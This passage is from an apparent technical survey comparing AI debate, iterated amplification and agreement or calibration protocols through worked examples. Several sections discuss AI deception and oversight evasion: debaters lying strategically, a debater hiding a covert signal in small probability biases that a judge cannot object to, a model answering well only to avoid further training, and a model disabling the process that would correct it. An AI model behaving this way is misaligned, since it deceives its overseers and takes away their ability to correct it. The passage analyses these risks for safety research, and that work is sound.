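The published definition needs a small change to cover this case. It requires agreement with probability greater than 1 − δ, which is impossible when δ = 0. It also requires both tolerances to be above zero, although Nayebi calls exact agreement a special case. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" and allowing tolerances of zero solves both problems.

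Replacing the judge with a convergence test is a more serious change. The judge in a debate connects the verdict to the truth by carrying out a disputed step or asking a person about it. A convergence test only compares two numbers, which requires no knowledge of the question.

Suppose both debaters answer "Bali", though both know that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. They meet the agreement criterion immediately, but their shared falsehood is not an equilibrium of the debate. The judge has no reason to prefer either debater, so each might expect to win half the time, whereas one who switched to "Alaska" and mentioned the passport would win. Honest agents can also agree on a wrong value, but these debaters know their answer is wrong, and only the reward for winning gives them a reason to say so.

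A debate can also succeed without agreement. At the end of the halving example, Alice and Bob still give different snapshots for step 700,000, but the judge has enough information to reach a correct verdict. Agreement between debaters is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a debate to succeed.

Nayebi's agents report their expectations honestly, so two debaters who know about the passport would never both say "Bali". But this assumption removes the problem that debate is supposed to solve. Nayebi leaves out strategic misreporting on the grounds that it can only make alignment harder. That may be a fair way to look for lower bounds, but a translation of debate has to represent lying, since the rules of debate exist to make lying a losing strategy.

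A further difficulty is that perfect Bayesians with unlimited computing power know the result of every fully specified computation. Two such agents would both know the correct final snapshot in the halving example and would have nothing to discuss. They could disagree only if the answer depended on something that computation cannot reveal, such as how a person would judge each step. Nayebi's agents with limited computing power do not solve this problem, because they can still calculate f for any given state. If a state includes the question and its correct answer, calculating f already settles the debate.

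The messages also serve a different purpose. In the halving example, Alice sends snapshots and Bob names a half. If they announced their expectations of f instead, Alice would say 1 and Bob would say 0 in every round, so the dispute would never narrow and the judge would learn nothing about where it lies.

A different choice of agents can preserve debate's success condition. One agent is the judge, and the other is an imaginary observer who knows the right answer. If the judge reaches the correct verdict with probability at least 2/3, the two agree for any δ above 1/3. However, this version leaves the debaters out of the agreement. They become part of the process that informs the judge, and the framework has no rule for how they choose what to say.

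### Which theorems survive at zero tolerance

Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)). The second term is infinite when ε and δ are zero, so only the first term, which grows with the number of states D, can still limit the number of messages. It does if the agents have a common prior, because their announcements then keep splitting the cells of their information partitions until they agree.

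For debate, this limit is too large to be useful. Suppose that each of the 2²⁰ steps in a computation depends on a yes-or-no human judgement, and that a state is a complete list of these judgements. D is then 2 to the power 1,048,576, a number with more than 315,000 digits. A debate over the same computation needs 20 halvings. The limit is an upper bound, so agents who exchange expectations may finish much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

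The general lower bound does not carry over either. It grows with log(1/ε), which is also infinite at ε = 0, whereas agents with a finite number of states can tell each other everything in a finite number of bits. The proof uses tasks that need more states as ε gets smaller, so it gives no bound for a fixed task at zero tolerance. The bound is also on bits exchanged between agents, whereas Li and colleagues' lower bound of about ρ^d is on questions to a person, which are the scarce resource in a debate. Exchanging millions of bits between two debaters would matter little if the judge had to read only one sentence.

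Exactness suits only the deterministic protocols, in which the honest side always wins. In the version of doubly-efficient debate for variable human judgements, Alice's probabilities may be slightly wrong, and the verdict only has to be correct with a probability of 2/3.

Prover-estimator debate is further from exact agreement, because Bob has to give probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth. If she knows enough to show that one of them is too low, she gains by challenging it, so Bob does best to match what she knows. This resembles approximate agreement on many subclaims, averaged over questions. In the hidden bug example, both debaters would give each function a 0.999 chance of working. They agree on every subclaim, and this agreement supports the correct verdict that Alice has not shown that the program works.

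The first version of Nayebi's framework appeared in February 2025, four months before prover-estimator debate, so its translation of debate could not have covered that protocol. The table in his AAAI paper includes prover-estimator debate, but groups it with the earlier protocols in one row and marks them all as not allowing approximate agreement. A translation with positive tolerances and one objective for each subclaim would fit prover-estimator debate better. It would still need a way to represent Alice's reason for challenging Bob's numbers, because she never announces her own and Nayebi's agents have no rewards.

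The same row marks debate as unable to handle participants whose time has different costs. This does not fit doubly-efficient debate, whose definition sets separate limits on the debaters' time, the judge's time and the number of human judgements. The row correctly marks debate as needing no common prior, but the reason is simpler than in Nayebi's framework. Most of these protocols involve no priors at all, because their guarantees hold for every question and every pattern of human answers.

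### How reliable is the judge?

Nayebi points out that debate depends on a correct and unbiased human judge. The theorems avoid this issue by defining the right answer as whatever follows from the person's answers to small questions, so a consistent bias in those answers changes what counts as right. Repeating the questions can average out random errors, but not a bias.

In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, the judge was a machine, a classifier that identified handwritten digits from only a few pixels, and two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could select pixels but not falsify them. Irving and colleagues consider this restriction essential, because debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden.

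Human judges bring their own beliefs to the task. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online to answer difficult two-choice questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before talking to it freely, while the other half went straight to the conversation. The researchers also varied whether participants earned more for good answers.

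Reading both sides made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. The model was right on three quarters of the questions, so a loss of 3 percentage points in accuracy on those, for example, would cancel a gain of 9 points on the rest.

In a second study, participants checked the model's longer answers by searching online, and one group also had research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

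Neither study tested debate, as no second system competed to expose the first. Participants also knew which answer the model preferred, which a debate can hide. The results suggest that presenting two sides is not enough when judges have good reason to trust the model, as they often will. They also cast doubt on some earlier encouraging results. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from an experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were right less often than those who had only one. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not, without learning to spot its mistakes. That strategy becomes less useful as models' knowledge comes to cover everything their judges know.

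There is little evidence on how judges cope with obfuscated arguments. Irving said in an online discussion that most experiments since the original work have lacked the power to detect the problem, and that he hopes for more studies with human participants and datasets that probe it.

Even a judge who reaches the right verdict may learn more from a debate than the answer to the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* proves this for the protocol in which Alice states a probability for each step. She can be slightly wrong without losing, and she can use these small errors to send information about something else. The amount she reveals in each round grows with the square of her bias, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

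For example, suppose K = 1 and the computation includes 2²⁰ steps at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely and which have little effect on the final answer. Alice raises the probability of "yes" at each of these steps by 1/1,200 if some hidden fact is true and lowers it by as much if it is false. This is half the permitted margin, so Bob would lose if he objected. The expected number of "yes" answers moves up or down by about 874, and the count has a standard deviation of 512. Someone who counted the "yes" answers could tell whether the fact was true with about 96% accuracy.

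The result is theoretical and measures the information in the transcript, so it does not show that a person would notice the signal or change her mind because of it. The paper proposes that Bob, who cross-examines Alice, also look for small errors that persist across rounds. This check limits such signalling but gives the judge more work.

The agreement framework could include the hidden fact as an extra objective, but Alice's signal would then wrongly count as progress. If the judge joined the debaters as a third agent and learned the fact from Alice, the agents' expectations would move closer together, which is how the framework measures progress. But Alice would have influenced the judge on a matter that nobody asked her about.

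## Iterated amplification as an agreement problem

In iterated amplification, a model learns to give the same answers as a person who has copies of the model to help her. Training rewards the model directly for agreeing with this overseer and involves no opponent, whereas debate keeps AI systems honest by rewarding an opponent for exposing them. Amplification therefore looks like the easiest of the three protocols to treat as a form of agreement.

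### The procedure

In *amplification*, a person answers a question with the help of a model M. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this combination Amp(M). In *distillation*, M learns to give Amp(M)'s answers without the person. The person then has a better model, which improves Amp(M), and the two steps repeat.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An AI could imitate people's judgements of the designs, but those may be far from the best possible, and evidence of how a design works out takes about ten years to collect. With amplification, a person asks copies of the model which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. She can split each question further, for instance by asking which groups of passengers a design would serve badly. To combine the answers,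 she has to make value judgements, such as how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. The model learns those judgements from the answers it learns to give, so nobody has to write them as a reward function.

In their implementation, four processes run at the same time:

1. A person answers sampled questions with the model's help, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
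2. A second model, the predictor, learns from these records to split questions and combine answers as the person does.
3. The predictor takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the main model's help.
4. The main model learns to give the resulting answers directly.

At first the main model answers at random, so the person gets useful results only on questions she can answer alone. The model learns to answer those, which lets her answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and so on. Each round of training uses only one level of splitting. The finished model answers questions without splitting them, and may reach its answers in a completely different way.

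This process approximates an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a limited time to answer a question and may put subquestions to copies of herself, who may consult further copies on the same terms. If everyone above the lowest level asks two subquestions, ten levels contain 1,023 people. HCH is the limit as the number of levels grows without bound. Nobody could run it, but it defines the answers the model should give. It also satisfies the equation HCH = Amp(HCH), because adding one more person at the top of an unlimited hierarchy changes nothing.

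### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one task, the model is given a permutation, a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and must compute where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. For 37 applications, the algorithm splits the problem into two subquestions, where the item is after 18 applications and where an item starting from there would be after another 18, and then looks up the last step. Each question about 18 applications splits into two about nine, and so on. Carried out in full, this takes 37 lookups, the same number as following the item one step at a time, whereas the trained model answers the whole question at once.

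The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern. On all five, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It did so even though the answers it copied kept changing and it received no external score indicating which were right.

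The predictor needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the algorithm, depending on the task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Splitting a question was easier to learn than answering it, and Christiano and colleagues expect the same to hold for realistic tasks, though with many more queries.

The experiments show that the training process can work when a good way of splitting the questions already exists. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they provide no evidence on whether people can find one for questions such as which transit system to choose. The algorithm also always received correct answers to its basic questions about the permutation or network, which a person often would not.

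### What Nayebi says about amplification

Nayebi does not mention amplification in the remark where he first translates CIRL and debate. In the AAAI version, he includes it in a table of earlier formalisms and says that his framework subsumes them all. But he does not specify which agents, states and objective amplification would have, either in the main text or in the appendices that set out the framework and prove the lower bounds.

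He does give a general reason to expect that a translation exists. The framework uses scalar rewards, which he says dominate practical work on AI safety, and he concludes that it can incorporate any previous protocol. This reason applies poorly to amplification, because Christiano and colleagues designed the method for tasks that have no external reward, where the objective is implicit in how a person splits questions and combines answers.

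Some entries in amplification's row of the table are also doubtful. The row lists amplification as unable to handle participants whose time differs in value, although the predictor is meant to save the person's time. It lists amplification as limited to a single task, although the model trains on a distribution of questions. The row also lists an upper bound for amplification. In the table, an explicit algorithm qualifies as an upper bound, and Christiano and colleagues do provide an algorithm, but they prove no limit on how long it takes.

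### A reconstruction

The translation below is a reconstruction, not Nayebi's own. It treats the amplified human and the model that learns from her as the two parties to the agreement, which is the most natural reading.

| In the framework | In amplification |
|---|---|
| Agents | The amplified human and the model in training |
| State | A question, with a list of the answers the amplified human would give to every possible question |
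| Objective f | Her answer to the question asked, as a number from 0 to 1 |
| Messages | The answers in the training data |
| ε | How far the model's answer may be from hers |
| δ | The share of questions on which it may be further away |

If the amplified human would answer "yes", counted as 1, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97, their answers differ by 0.03. Distillation succeeds when this difference is at most ε on all but a fraction δ of questions.

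A state has to include the whole list because the model must learn from her answers to some questions how she would answer others. For 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there are more than 2^1000 states, a number with 302 digits. Nayebi's upper bound is useless with this many states, since the amplified human could tell the model all the answers in 1,000 bits. A model that needs fewer bits must have a prior that links the answers, so that learning some of them makes others predictable. How well distillation works depends mostly on that prior, which the framework takes as given.

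Nayebi's general lower bound applies if the answers are unrelated, because the model has to receive each one separately. The permutation task is at the other extreme, since 7,000 queries were enough for the predictor to learn how to split the questions about any of the roughly 10^89 permutations of 64 items.

Nayebi's definition leaves open whose probability 1 − δ is. In this translation, it can be the frequency with which questions come up in training, but the guarantee then covers only that mix of questions. Suppose δ is 0.001 and one kind of question makes up 0.1% of the training data. The model can get every question of that kind wrong and still meet the criterion. If the person later finds such subquestions useful and asks one in half of her cases, she will get a wrong subanswer each time. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the training questions to cover all the subquestions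 that will arise, as well as the questions people care about. They could choose a suitable mix at the start of their experiments, but in a realistic application the designer would have to construct it.

### An overseer made partly of the model

In Aumann's setting, both people listen and may change their minds, but in distillation only the model changes. The amplified human has nothing to learn from the model about what her own answer is, so reaching agreement means that the model imitates her. Results about how long a two-way conversation takes therefore add little here.

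Her answers change between rounds, but for a reason that the framework does not cover. Suppose she can at first answer only "don't know" to a hard question, and the model learns to give the same answer, so they agree. The model then gets better at the subquestions, and with its help she can now answer "yes". The two disagree again, although neither has received new information about the state. In the framework, agents learn about a fixed f, but here f is the amplified human's answer, which depends on the model, so every round of training creates a new agreement problem.

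The parties' knowledge does not fit the framework well either. In the experiments, the model saw the whole permutation or network, while the algorithm standing in for the person saw only a few facts at a time. As in debates about a fully specified computation, what the model saw already determined the answers, and amplification mainly gave it a way to compute them.

Nayebi's agents with limited computing power come closer to amplification because they also use trees, though of random samples instead of subquestions. They have to build the whole tree before they start talking, so the computation they need grows exponentially. Amplification avoids this by training the model on one level, then using the trained model to build the next. This step could make amplification computationally feasible, but the framework has no counterpart to it.

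Amplification fits the framework's assumption of honest reports better than debate does, because each copy of the model is trained only to answer the question it receives. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage over human organisations, which have to manage politics and conflicting preferences. However, this advantage holds only while the model learns by imitation, and they expect that many important applications would instead train the model to maximise a reward defined by the amplified human's judgements. Such a model can gain by giving answers that look better to the human than they are, so the assumption of honesty would need a defence.

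### How errors accumulate

Amplification succeeds if the final model approximates HCH, but close agreement between the model and its overseer in every round does not guarantee this. Suppose each question splits into two for ten levels, one wrong subanswer makes the answer wrong, and distillation introduces an independent error in 0.1% of answers at each level. The model is right with probability 0.999 on the lowest level. On the next, it needs two right subanswers and no new error, which has a probability of 0.999³. At the top, the exponent is the number of questions in the whole tree, so the model is right with probability 0.999^1023, or about 0.36, even though it agreed with its overseer on 99.9% of questions in every round.

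Without independence, the share of trees containing an error could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if the errors all fall in the same 0.1% of trees, and it can reach 100% if they are spread as evenly as possible, because 1,023 times 0.1% is more than 100%. Agreement with δ = 0.001 in each round therefore guarantees nothing about the final answer when a single error can make it wrong.

The harm from small errors also depends on how the person combines the subanswers. Suppose each round of distillation shifts a numerical answer by at most 0.001. If she averages two subanswers at each level, the error after ten levels is at most 0.01. If she adds them, the error can reach 1.023, which is more than the range of f.

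Errors built up in this way in Christiano and colleagues' results, though mildly. In the permutation task, the model was always less accurate than its amplified version. The amplified version was slightly less accurate at each level than the model one level down, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. The researchers moved on to larger problems only when the model matched at least 85% of the answers it was learning from.

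A person can reduce the effect of errors by asking each subquestion in three different ways and taking the majority answer. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, about three in a million majority answers will be wrong. The error rate of the model's answers then stays near 0.1% at any depth. But copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and voting cannot remove a mistake that all three copies make.

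Checking is more reliable where it is possible. In the shortest-path task, the algorithm tests whether the model's suggested next point is adjacent to the current one, and returns a question mark if it is not. The agreement criterion does not account for such checks, because it compares two answers regardless of how they were reached.

### Answers that only support each other

A model and its overseer can also agree perfectly on answers that have no basis. Suppose that when the human is asked whether design A is safer than design B, she asks a copy of the model whether B is more dangerous than A and repeats its reply. When asked whether B is more dangerous than A, she asks a copy whether A is safer than B and again repeats the reply. If the model answers "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, the amplified human gives the same answers, so distillation doesn't change the model's answers.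 Either pair satisfies the agreement criterion even with ε = δ = 0.

The answers in each pair are self-consistent, meaning that M = Amp(M) for every question. A circular decomposition can have many self-consistent sets of answers, or none. It has none if, for example, a person answers a question by asking a copy the same question and giving the opposite of the copy's answer.

If a decomposition always ends in questions the person can answer alone, and she always combines the same subanswers in the same way, there is exactly one consistent set of answers. Her own answers settle the lowest level, and each higher level is determined by the answers below it. This set can still be wrong if she makes mistakes, but it cannot depend on the model's initial answers in training.

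Circular questions are not always harmful. The model also learned the shortest-path task, in which the algorithm looks for the first point on the way from x to y partly by asking that same question. The algorithm gets a second candidate by either asking again or picking a random neighbour of x, and then asks which of the two is closer. The random neighbours introduce possibilities that the model has not suggested, and the comparison favours the better ones. If the algorithm had only repeated the answer it received, any answer would have been self-consistent.

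HCH has the same weakness if some questions lead to others without end, because the equation HCH = Amp(HCH) may then have several solutions. If every chain of questions ends, HCH is well defined, and amplification can be reconstructed differently, by requiring the model to agree with HCH itself instead of the current round's amplified human. This version preserves amplification's success condition. But nobody can run HCH, so it cannot send messages, and the framework's results about communication do not apply.

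### Can people split hard questions?

Everything so far assumes that people can break hard questions into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues argue that this requirement is weaker than it sounds. The collaboration can be very inefficient, because a team of ten copies of the model that does only 10% better than one copy still gives the model something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that a human team could not do in parallel. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite their internal conflicts.

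Organisations are imperfect evidence, however, because their members bring years of experience to the job. A good translator knows what sounds natural without being able to say why, and a strong Go player has learned from thousands of games which positions look promising. A person who can only write down subquestions may be unable to pass this knowledge on. Scientific insight poses the same problem, since people often cannot explain how they thought of a new idea.

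One answer is that the model can develop such intuitions even if the person cannot describe them. Amplification closely resembles the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by searching a few moves ahead, training a network to predict the results of the search, and then using that network to search further. No one had to explain to the network what a good position looks like. Similarly, a person could have copies of the model try out and evaluate many ideas, and the model could learn which kinds tend to succeed.

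Christiano and colleagues point out a gap in this comparison. The rules of Go determine who has won, which gives the search an external objective, whereas amplification relies on the person's judgement. The more widely a search explores, the more likely it is to find ideas that appeal to her judgement without being good. An amplified search could therefore be strong enough to find new ideas but no longer safe to imitate.

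The size of the pieces involves a similar trade-off. If each person sees only a sentence or two, nobody reads enough of a manipulative document to be taken in by it, but a translator can't use their feel for the whole text. Small pieces also offer incomplete protection, because a large enough hierarchy can carry out any computation, which might include following harmful instructions in a document that nobody has read in full. People who see only fragments are less likely to notice this happening.

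### Does the copy keep its overseer's aims?

Even if people can split every question well, distillation has to produce a model that is still trying to help. One objection is that a model trained to behave in some way will only mostly behave that way. For example, image classifiers that are accurate on ordinary pictures can fail on pictures with very slight alterations. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people want many other things. A small difference between the model's aims and the person's might not matter at first, but each round of amplification builds a more capable system out of the previous model, and that system may face situations that no earlier round covered.

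Supporters of amplification can reply that training continues on whatever questions the system faces, so the model learns from unusual cases as they appear. They can add that the model only has to avoid mistakes that nobody can correct, rather than copy the person exactly. This may be easier to learn because the model can stay well away from anything that might be irreversible. But this works only if the early mistakes are correctable, and training cannot continue if the model's first serious mistake is to disable the process that would have corrected it.

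The agreement framework makes this disagreement clear but does not resolve it. If a system answers a million questions a day, δ = 0.001 leaves 1,000 of those answers unconstrained. People can find and correct ordinary errors, but if even one error could be catastrophic, the dangerous questions need a separate, far smaller tolerance, as Nayebi advises.

Agreement on answers also cannot distinguish a model that is trying to help from one that gives the same good answers for some other reason, such as to avoid further training. The two models' answers differ only on questions that have not yet come up. The approach described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore adds oversight to amplification, with Amp(M) overseeing M whenever the training target changes. This helps only if the overseer examines something other than the model's answers, such as how the model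 arrives at them. The reconstruction cannot represent such evidence, because f records only the answer.

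## Agreement and accuracy, and agreement between agents who are not Bayesian

A model and its overseer can agree on answers that have no basis, as happens with circular questions in amplification. Ideal agents can agree on a bad answer even if they share a prior, report honestly and have unlimited computing power.

The simplest case is the earlier example of the two fair coins. If the coins are written as bits, A and B each hold a random 0 or 1, and f is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise. From the start, both give f an expected value of 1/2, although their bits together determine it.

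The same thing can happen when a person and an AI system know different kinds of things. Suppose the traveller wants either calm water or surf, and only she knows which. Only her assistant knows whether the sea at a certain beach is calm or rough. If all four combinations are equally likely, both give the beach a 1/2 chance of suiting her. A protocol that stops once their expectations match would stop at that point.

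### When agreement implies accuracy

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) looks for a condition on the agents' information that rules out such cases. It calls an agent accurate if her expectation is close to the pooled expectation, which is what both agents would believe if they shared everything they knew. This kind of accuracy is limited, because agents who share everything may still know too little or have a bad prior.

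The condition is that the agents' pieces of information are *substitutes*, meaning that learning what A knows reduces the average squared error no more for someone who already knows what B knows than for someone who does not. On its own, A's bit leaves the best guess at 1/2 and the average squared error at 1/4. For someone who knows B's bit, A's bit settles the answer and reduces the error from 1/4 to 0. The two bits are therefore *complements*, the opposite of substitutes.

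The exact definition also covers every point partway through a conversation. Suppose the messages so far have narrowed A's possible information to a set S and B's to a set T. An onlooker who has heard only the messages knows S and T and nothing else. The information satisfies *rectangle substitutes* if, for every S and T,

average of (pooled expectation − B's expectation)² ≤ average of (A's expectation − onlooker's expectation)².

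The left side is what A's remaining information is worth to B, and the right side is what it is worth to the onlooker.

Adding a third bit to the two-bit example shows why the inequality has to hold for every S and T. Suppose both agents also see a third fair bit, and the new f is the average of that bit and the old f. Before the conversation, both sides of the inequality equal 1/16, so it holds. The agents then announce the same number, 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the third bit, and both are always wrong by 1/4. Their announcements make the third bit common knowledge, so only the original problem remains and the inequality no longer holds.

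Frongillo and colleagues prove that under rectangle substitutes, any protocol that makes the agents agree also makes them accurate. If ε is a quarter of the average squared gap between their expectations, each agent's average squared distance from the pooled expectation is at most 10ε^(1/3).

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the agents nearly agree, their expectations usually fall in the same interval, so B would learn little from hearing which interval contains A's. Once an onlooker knows that interval, the rest of A's information adds little, because it can move his estimate only within that interval. By the substitutes condition, the rest of A's information adds no more for B than for the onlooker. So B already has nearly everything useful that A could tell him.

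The bound is informative only when the agents agree very closely. An agent's average squared error cannot exceed 1/4, so the theorem guarantees nothing until ε is below 1/64,000, which corresponds to a typical gap (the root of the average squared gap) of about 0.008. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 requires a typical gap of about 0.00006. The theorem also shows that, under rectangle substitutes, agents who agree closely enough stay fairly close, whereas Aaronson had warned that in general agents may nearly agree for many steps and then disagree violently.

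### Which experts have substitutable knowledge

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the condition is reasonable when both parties observe noisy versions of the same signal, as two doctors might when they examine the same patient.

Whether it holds depends on how common the disease is. Suppose each doctor is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. If half of all patients have the disease, the first opinion lowers the average squared error by 0.09 and the second by 0.04, so the opinions are substitutes. If 1% of patients have it, the first opinion lowers the error by about 0.0002 and the second by about 0.0006, so the opinions are complements. In that case, one positive opinion raises the probability of disease only to 4%, while two raise it to 14%.

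Small violations like this one weaken the theorem only slightly. Frongillo and colleagues show that if the inequality fails by at most some amount on average, the error bound grows by no more than that amount, here about 0.0004. But squared error gives little weight to rare events. In their example, two experts who put the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻² count as agreeing closely. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to other measures, including one that treats these two estimates as far apart, though the substitutes condition must then hold under the new measure too.

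The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the two doctors announce exact probabilities, each announcement reveals that doctor's finding, and they reach the pooled answer even for the rare disease.

People and AI systems may often have complementary knowledge. The traveller's wishes and the state of the sea are complements, and many requests to an assistant also combine what a person wants with facts she does not know. The theorem gives the least assurance in these cases, even though they are a main reason to consult an assistant.

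### Calibration instead of a common prior

The agents so far have been Bayesians with a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a requirement that each agent's predictions fit what happens. Its example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model was trained on data from far more patients than she has seen, but she notices things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

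For each patient, the conversation runs as follows:

1. The model sees its data, the doctor sees the patient, and neither sees the other's information.
2. The model predicts the outcome as a number from 0 to 1.
3. The doctor replies with her own prediction, the model revises its prediction, and they continue in turn until two successive predictions differ by less than ε.
4. Both learn the true outcome and move on to the next patient.

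A forecaster is *calibrated* if the event happens 70% of the time when she says 0.7. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) distinguishes this from *cross-calibration*, which also requires her to be calibrated for each forecast the other party might have made. *Conversation calibration* requires this in every round, given the forecast from the previous round.

Suppose the model predicts 0.4 in 100 cases and the doctor predicts 0.7 in reply. If she is conversation calibrated, the event happens in 70 of those cases. The model's average squared error is then 0.30 and hers is 0.21. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 0.3 gap between their predictions. So whenever a calibrated party disagrees with the last prediction, the new prediction is more accurate on average.

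This keeps the conversation short. If more than a fraction δ of cases are still unsettled after a round, that round's predictions have lowered the average squared error by at least about δε². The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there are at most about 1/(δε²) such rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound for Bayesians with a common prior. The final predictions are also more accurate on average than either party's first ones, and the guaranteed improvement grows with the number of rounds.

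A Bayesian's prediction must be right given the entire conversation, but conversation calibration depends only on a party's current prediction and the last one it heard, with the latter grouped into a limited number of ranges. An algorithm can therefore achieve it without enormous computation. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that starts with the original model's predictions and is approximately conversation calibrated, whoever the other party is.

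Their theorem avoids two problems with Nayebi's framework. In the earlier two-state test, talking could not bring the traveller's 0.9 and her friend's 0.1 closer together. If they kept predicting 0.9 and 0.1 for a long series of passports, they could not both be calibrated, because the passports would arrive in time at a single frequency. The probability 1 − δ also has a clear meaning, as the share of actual cases in which the parties agree.

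The theorem requires a long record of outcomes. With ε = δ = 0.1, the parties agree within 2,000 rounds in 90% of cases, but the theorem may apply only after on the order of a billion cases. With ε = δ = 1/4, the figures are 128 rounds and about 260,000 cases. These case counts omit constants and are upper bounds, so fewer cases may be enough.

The doctor also has to be conversation calibrated, but she can't be programmed to run an algorithm that ensures it. This requirement is much weaker than perfect rationality, but the theorem does not show that people meet it. For example, the guarantee fails if she becomes overconfident whenever the model disagrees with her.

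People may find it easier to recommend an action than to state a probability. In another version of the protocol, the parties exchange only the actions they think best, and they agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best. This takes at most about 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 for ε = δ = 0.1, no matter how many numbers describe the outcome. This version suits the traveller and her friend, who expected 0.61 and 0.59 respectively from Bali and both expected 0.6 from Alaska. They would recommend different destinations, but each would think the other's choice only 0.01 worse, so neither would have much reason to keep arguing.

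With more than two parties, the bound on rounds grows in proportion to their number. It is enough for one party to be conversation calibrated with each of the others, and for each of them to be conversation calibrated with that party.

Bayesians with a correct prior are always conversation calibrated, so this framework contains Aaronson's setting as a special case in the strict sense and gives a guarantee of the same form for a single conversation. Nayebi says that his own framework can include this one. But conversation calibration relies on step 4, in which both parties learn the outcome, and debate and amplification are meant partly for questions whose outcomes are never learned or take too long to learn. A city that waits ten years to see how a transit design performs cannot collect the thousands of outcomes needed to calibrate predictions about such designs.

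### Pooling what each party knows

Calibration alone does not solve the two-bit problem. If A and B receive new random bits every day and always say 1/2, they agree immediately, and both are conversation calibrated because the bits differ on half of the days.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, acknowledge that the earlier theorem does not address information aggregation. They fill this gap by guaranteeing that the parties' final predictions are about as accurate as the best rule from some class of rules that use both parties' information, although neither party ever sees the other's data.

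This requires two conditions. The first, called *no conversation swap regret*, strengthens conversation calibration. For example, across all the cases where the other party has just said 0.4 and the doctor replies 0.7, no rule in her own class that uses only what she can see may predict better than her 0.7 does.

The second is a *weak-learning* condition on the classes of rules. For every distribution of cases, if some rule that uses both parties' information predicts better than a constant, then some rule that uses only one party's information must also beat a constant, even if only slightly. So whenever the parties could still improve by combining their knowledge, at least one of them can find some improvement alone.

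Linear rules, which add up the available measurements with fixed weights, meet this condition. A linear rule can beat a constant only if at least one measurement is correlated with the outcome, and the party with that measurement can use it. The parties can therefore do at least about as well as the best linear rule for their combined data. For Bayesians, this holds for any correct common prior.

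For the two bits, however, the best linear rule always predicts 1/2, because neither bit is correlated with whether they differ. The theorem still holds but guarantees nothing useful. If f were instead the average of the two bits, a linear rule would predict it perfectly, so the parties' predictions would have to become nearly perfect too. How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on how well a simple rule can use the combined information.

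In these protocols, the parties discuss each case over multiple rounds. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) instead studies agents who each learn only once and then pass their predictions through a network.

### Alignment through competing providers

All of these agents try to predict well. Collina and colleagues classify earlier agreement protocols, including their own and Nayebi's, as protocols for cooperative agents. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, they ask what happens when each AI provider wants to influence what the user does.

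In one example, a doctor consults several models that advise on treatment. Each model favours effective drugs, but also drugs made by the company that sponsors it. No model shares the doctor's aims, but the companies gain sales at each other's expense. If every relevant company sponsors a model, the biases cancel out and the average of the models' aims is exactly the doctor's own.

More generally, they assume that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions, with no negative weights and a constant added, is within ε of the user's utility function for every action and state. The user does not need to know the weights. The providers all have the same information, and everyone has the same prior. Each provider first commits to a rule for how its model will converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it, and the user then decides how to use the models.

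An example with two providers shows why competition helps. Suppose the doctor's patients get an average benefit of 0.6, and a perfectly aligned model would raise it to 0.7. Either provider could switch to behaving as the aligned model would. If the result is the same whichever one switches, the two providers' gains from switching average 0.1, because the effects on sales cancel out. At least one of them would therefore gain by switching, so the present situation isn't an equilibrium.

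| How the user works with the models | Further assumption | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| She talks to all of them and responds as well as possible | A perfectly aligned model could teach her the best action | Within 2ε of what an aligned model would give her |
| She talks to all of them, reports her expectations honestly and usually picks the better actions | The information consists of substitutes | Within 2ε of the best possible result, less allowances for errors in her estimates and choices |
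| She tests them all and then uses only the best | None about the information | Within 2ε of what an aligned model would give her |

The proof of the second result has a gap. It uses Frongillo and colleagues' substitutes theorem as if it limited the error in every case, but the theorem limits only the average squared error. A version with larger allowances can probably be proved, since a small average leaves few cases with large errors. The published allowances are already too large for practical use. With two possible actions and ε = 0, guaranteeing the user a result within 0.2 of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, would take more than 10²⁴ rounds of conversation.

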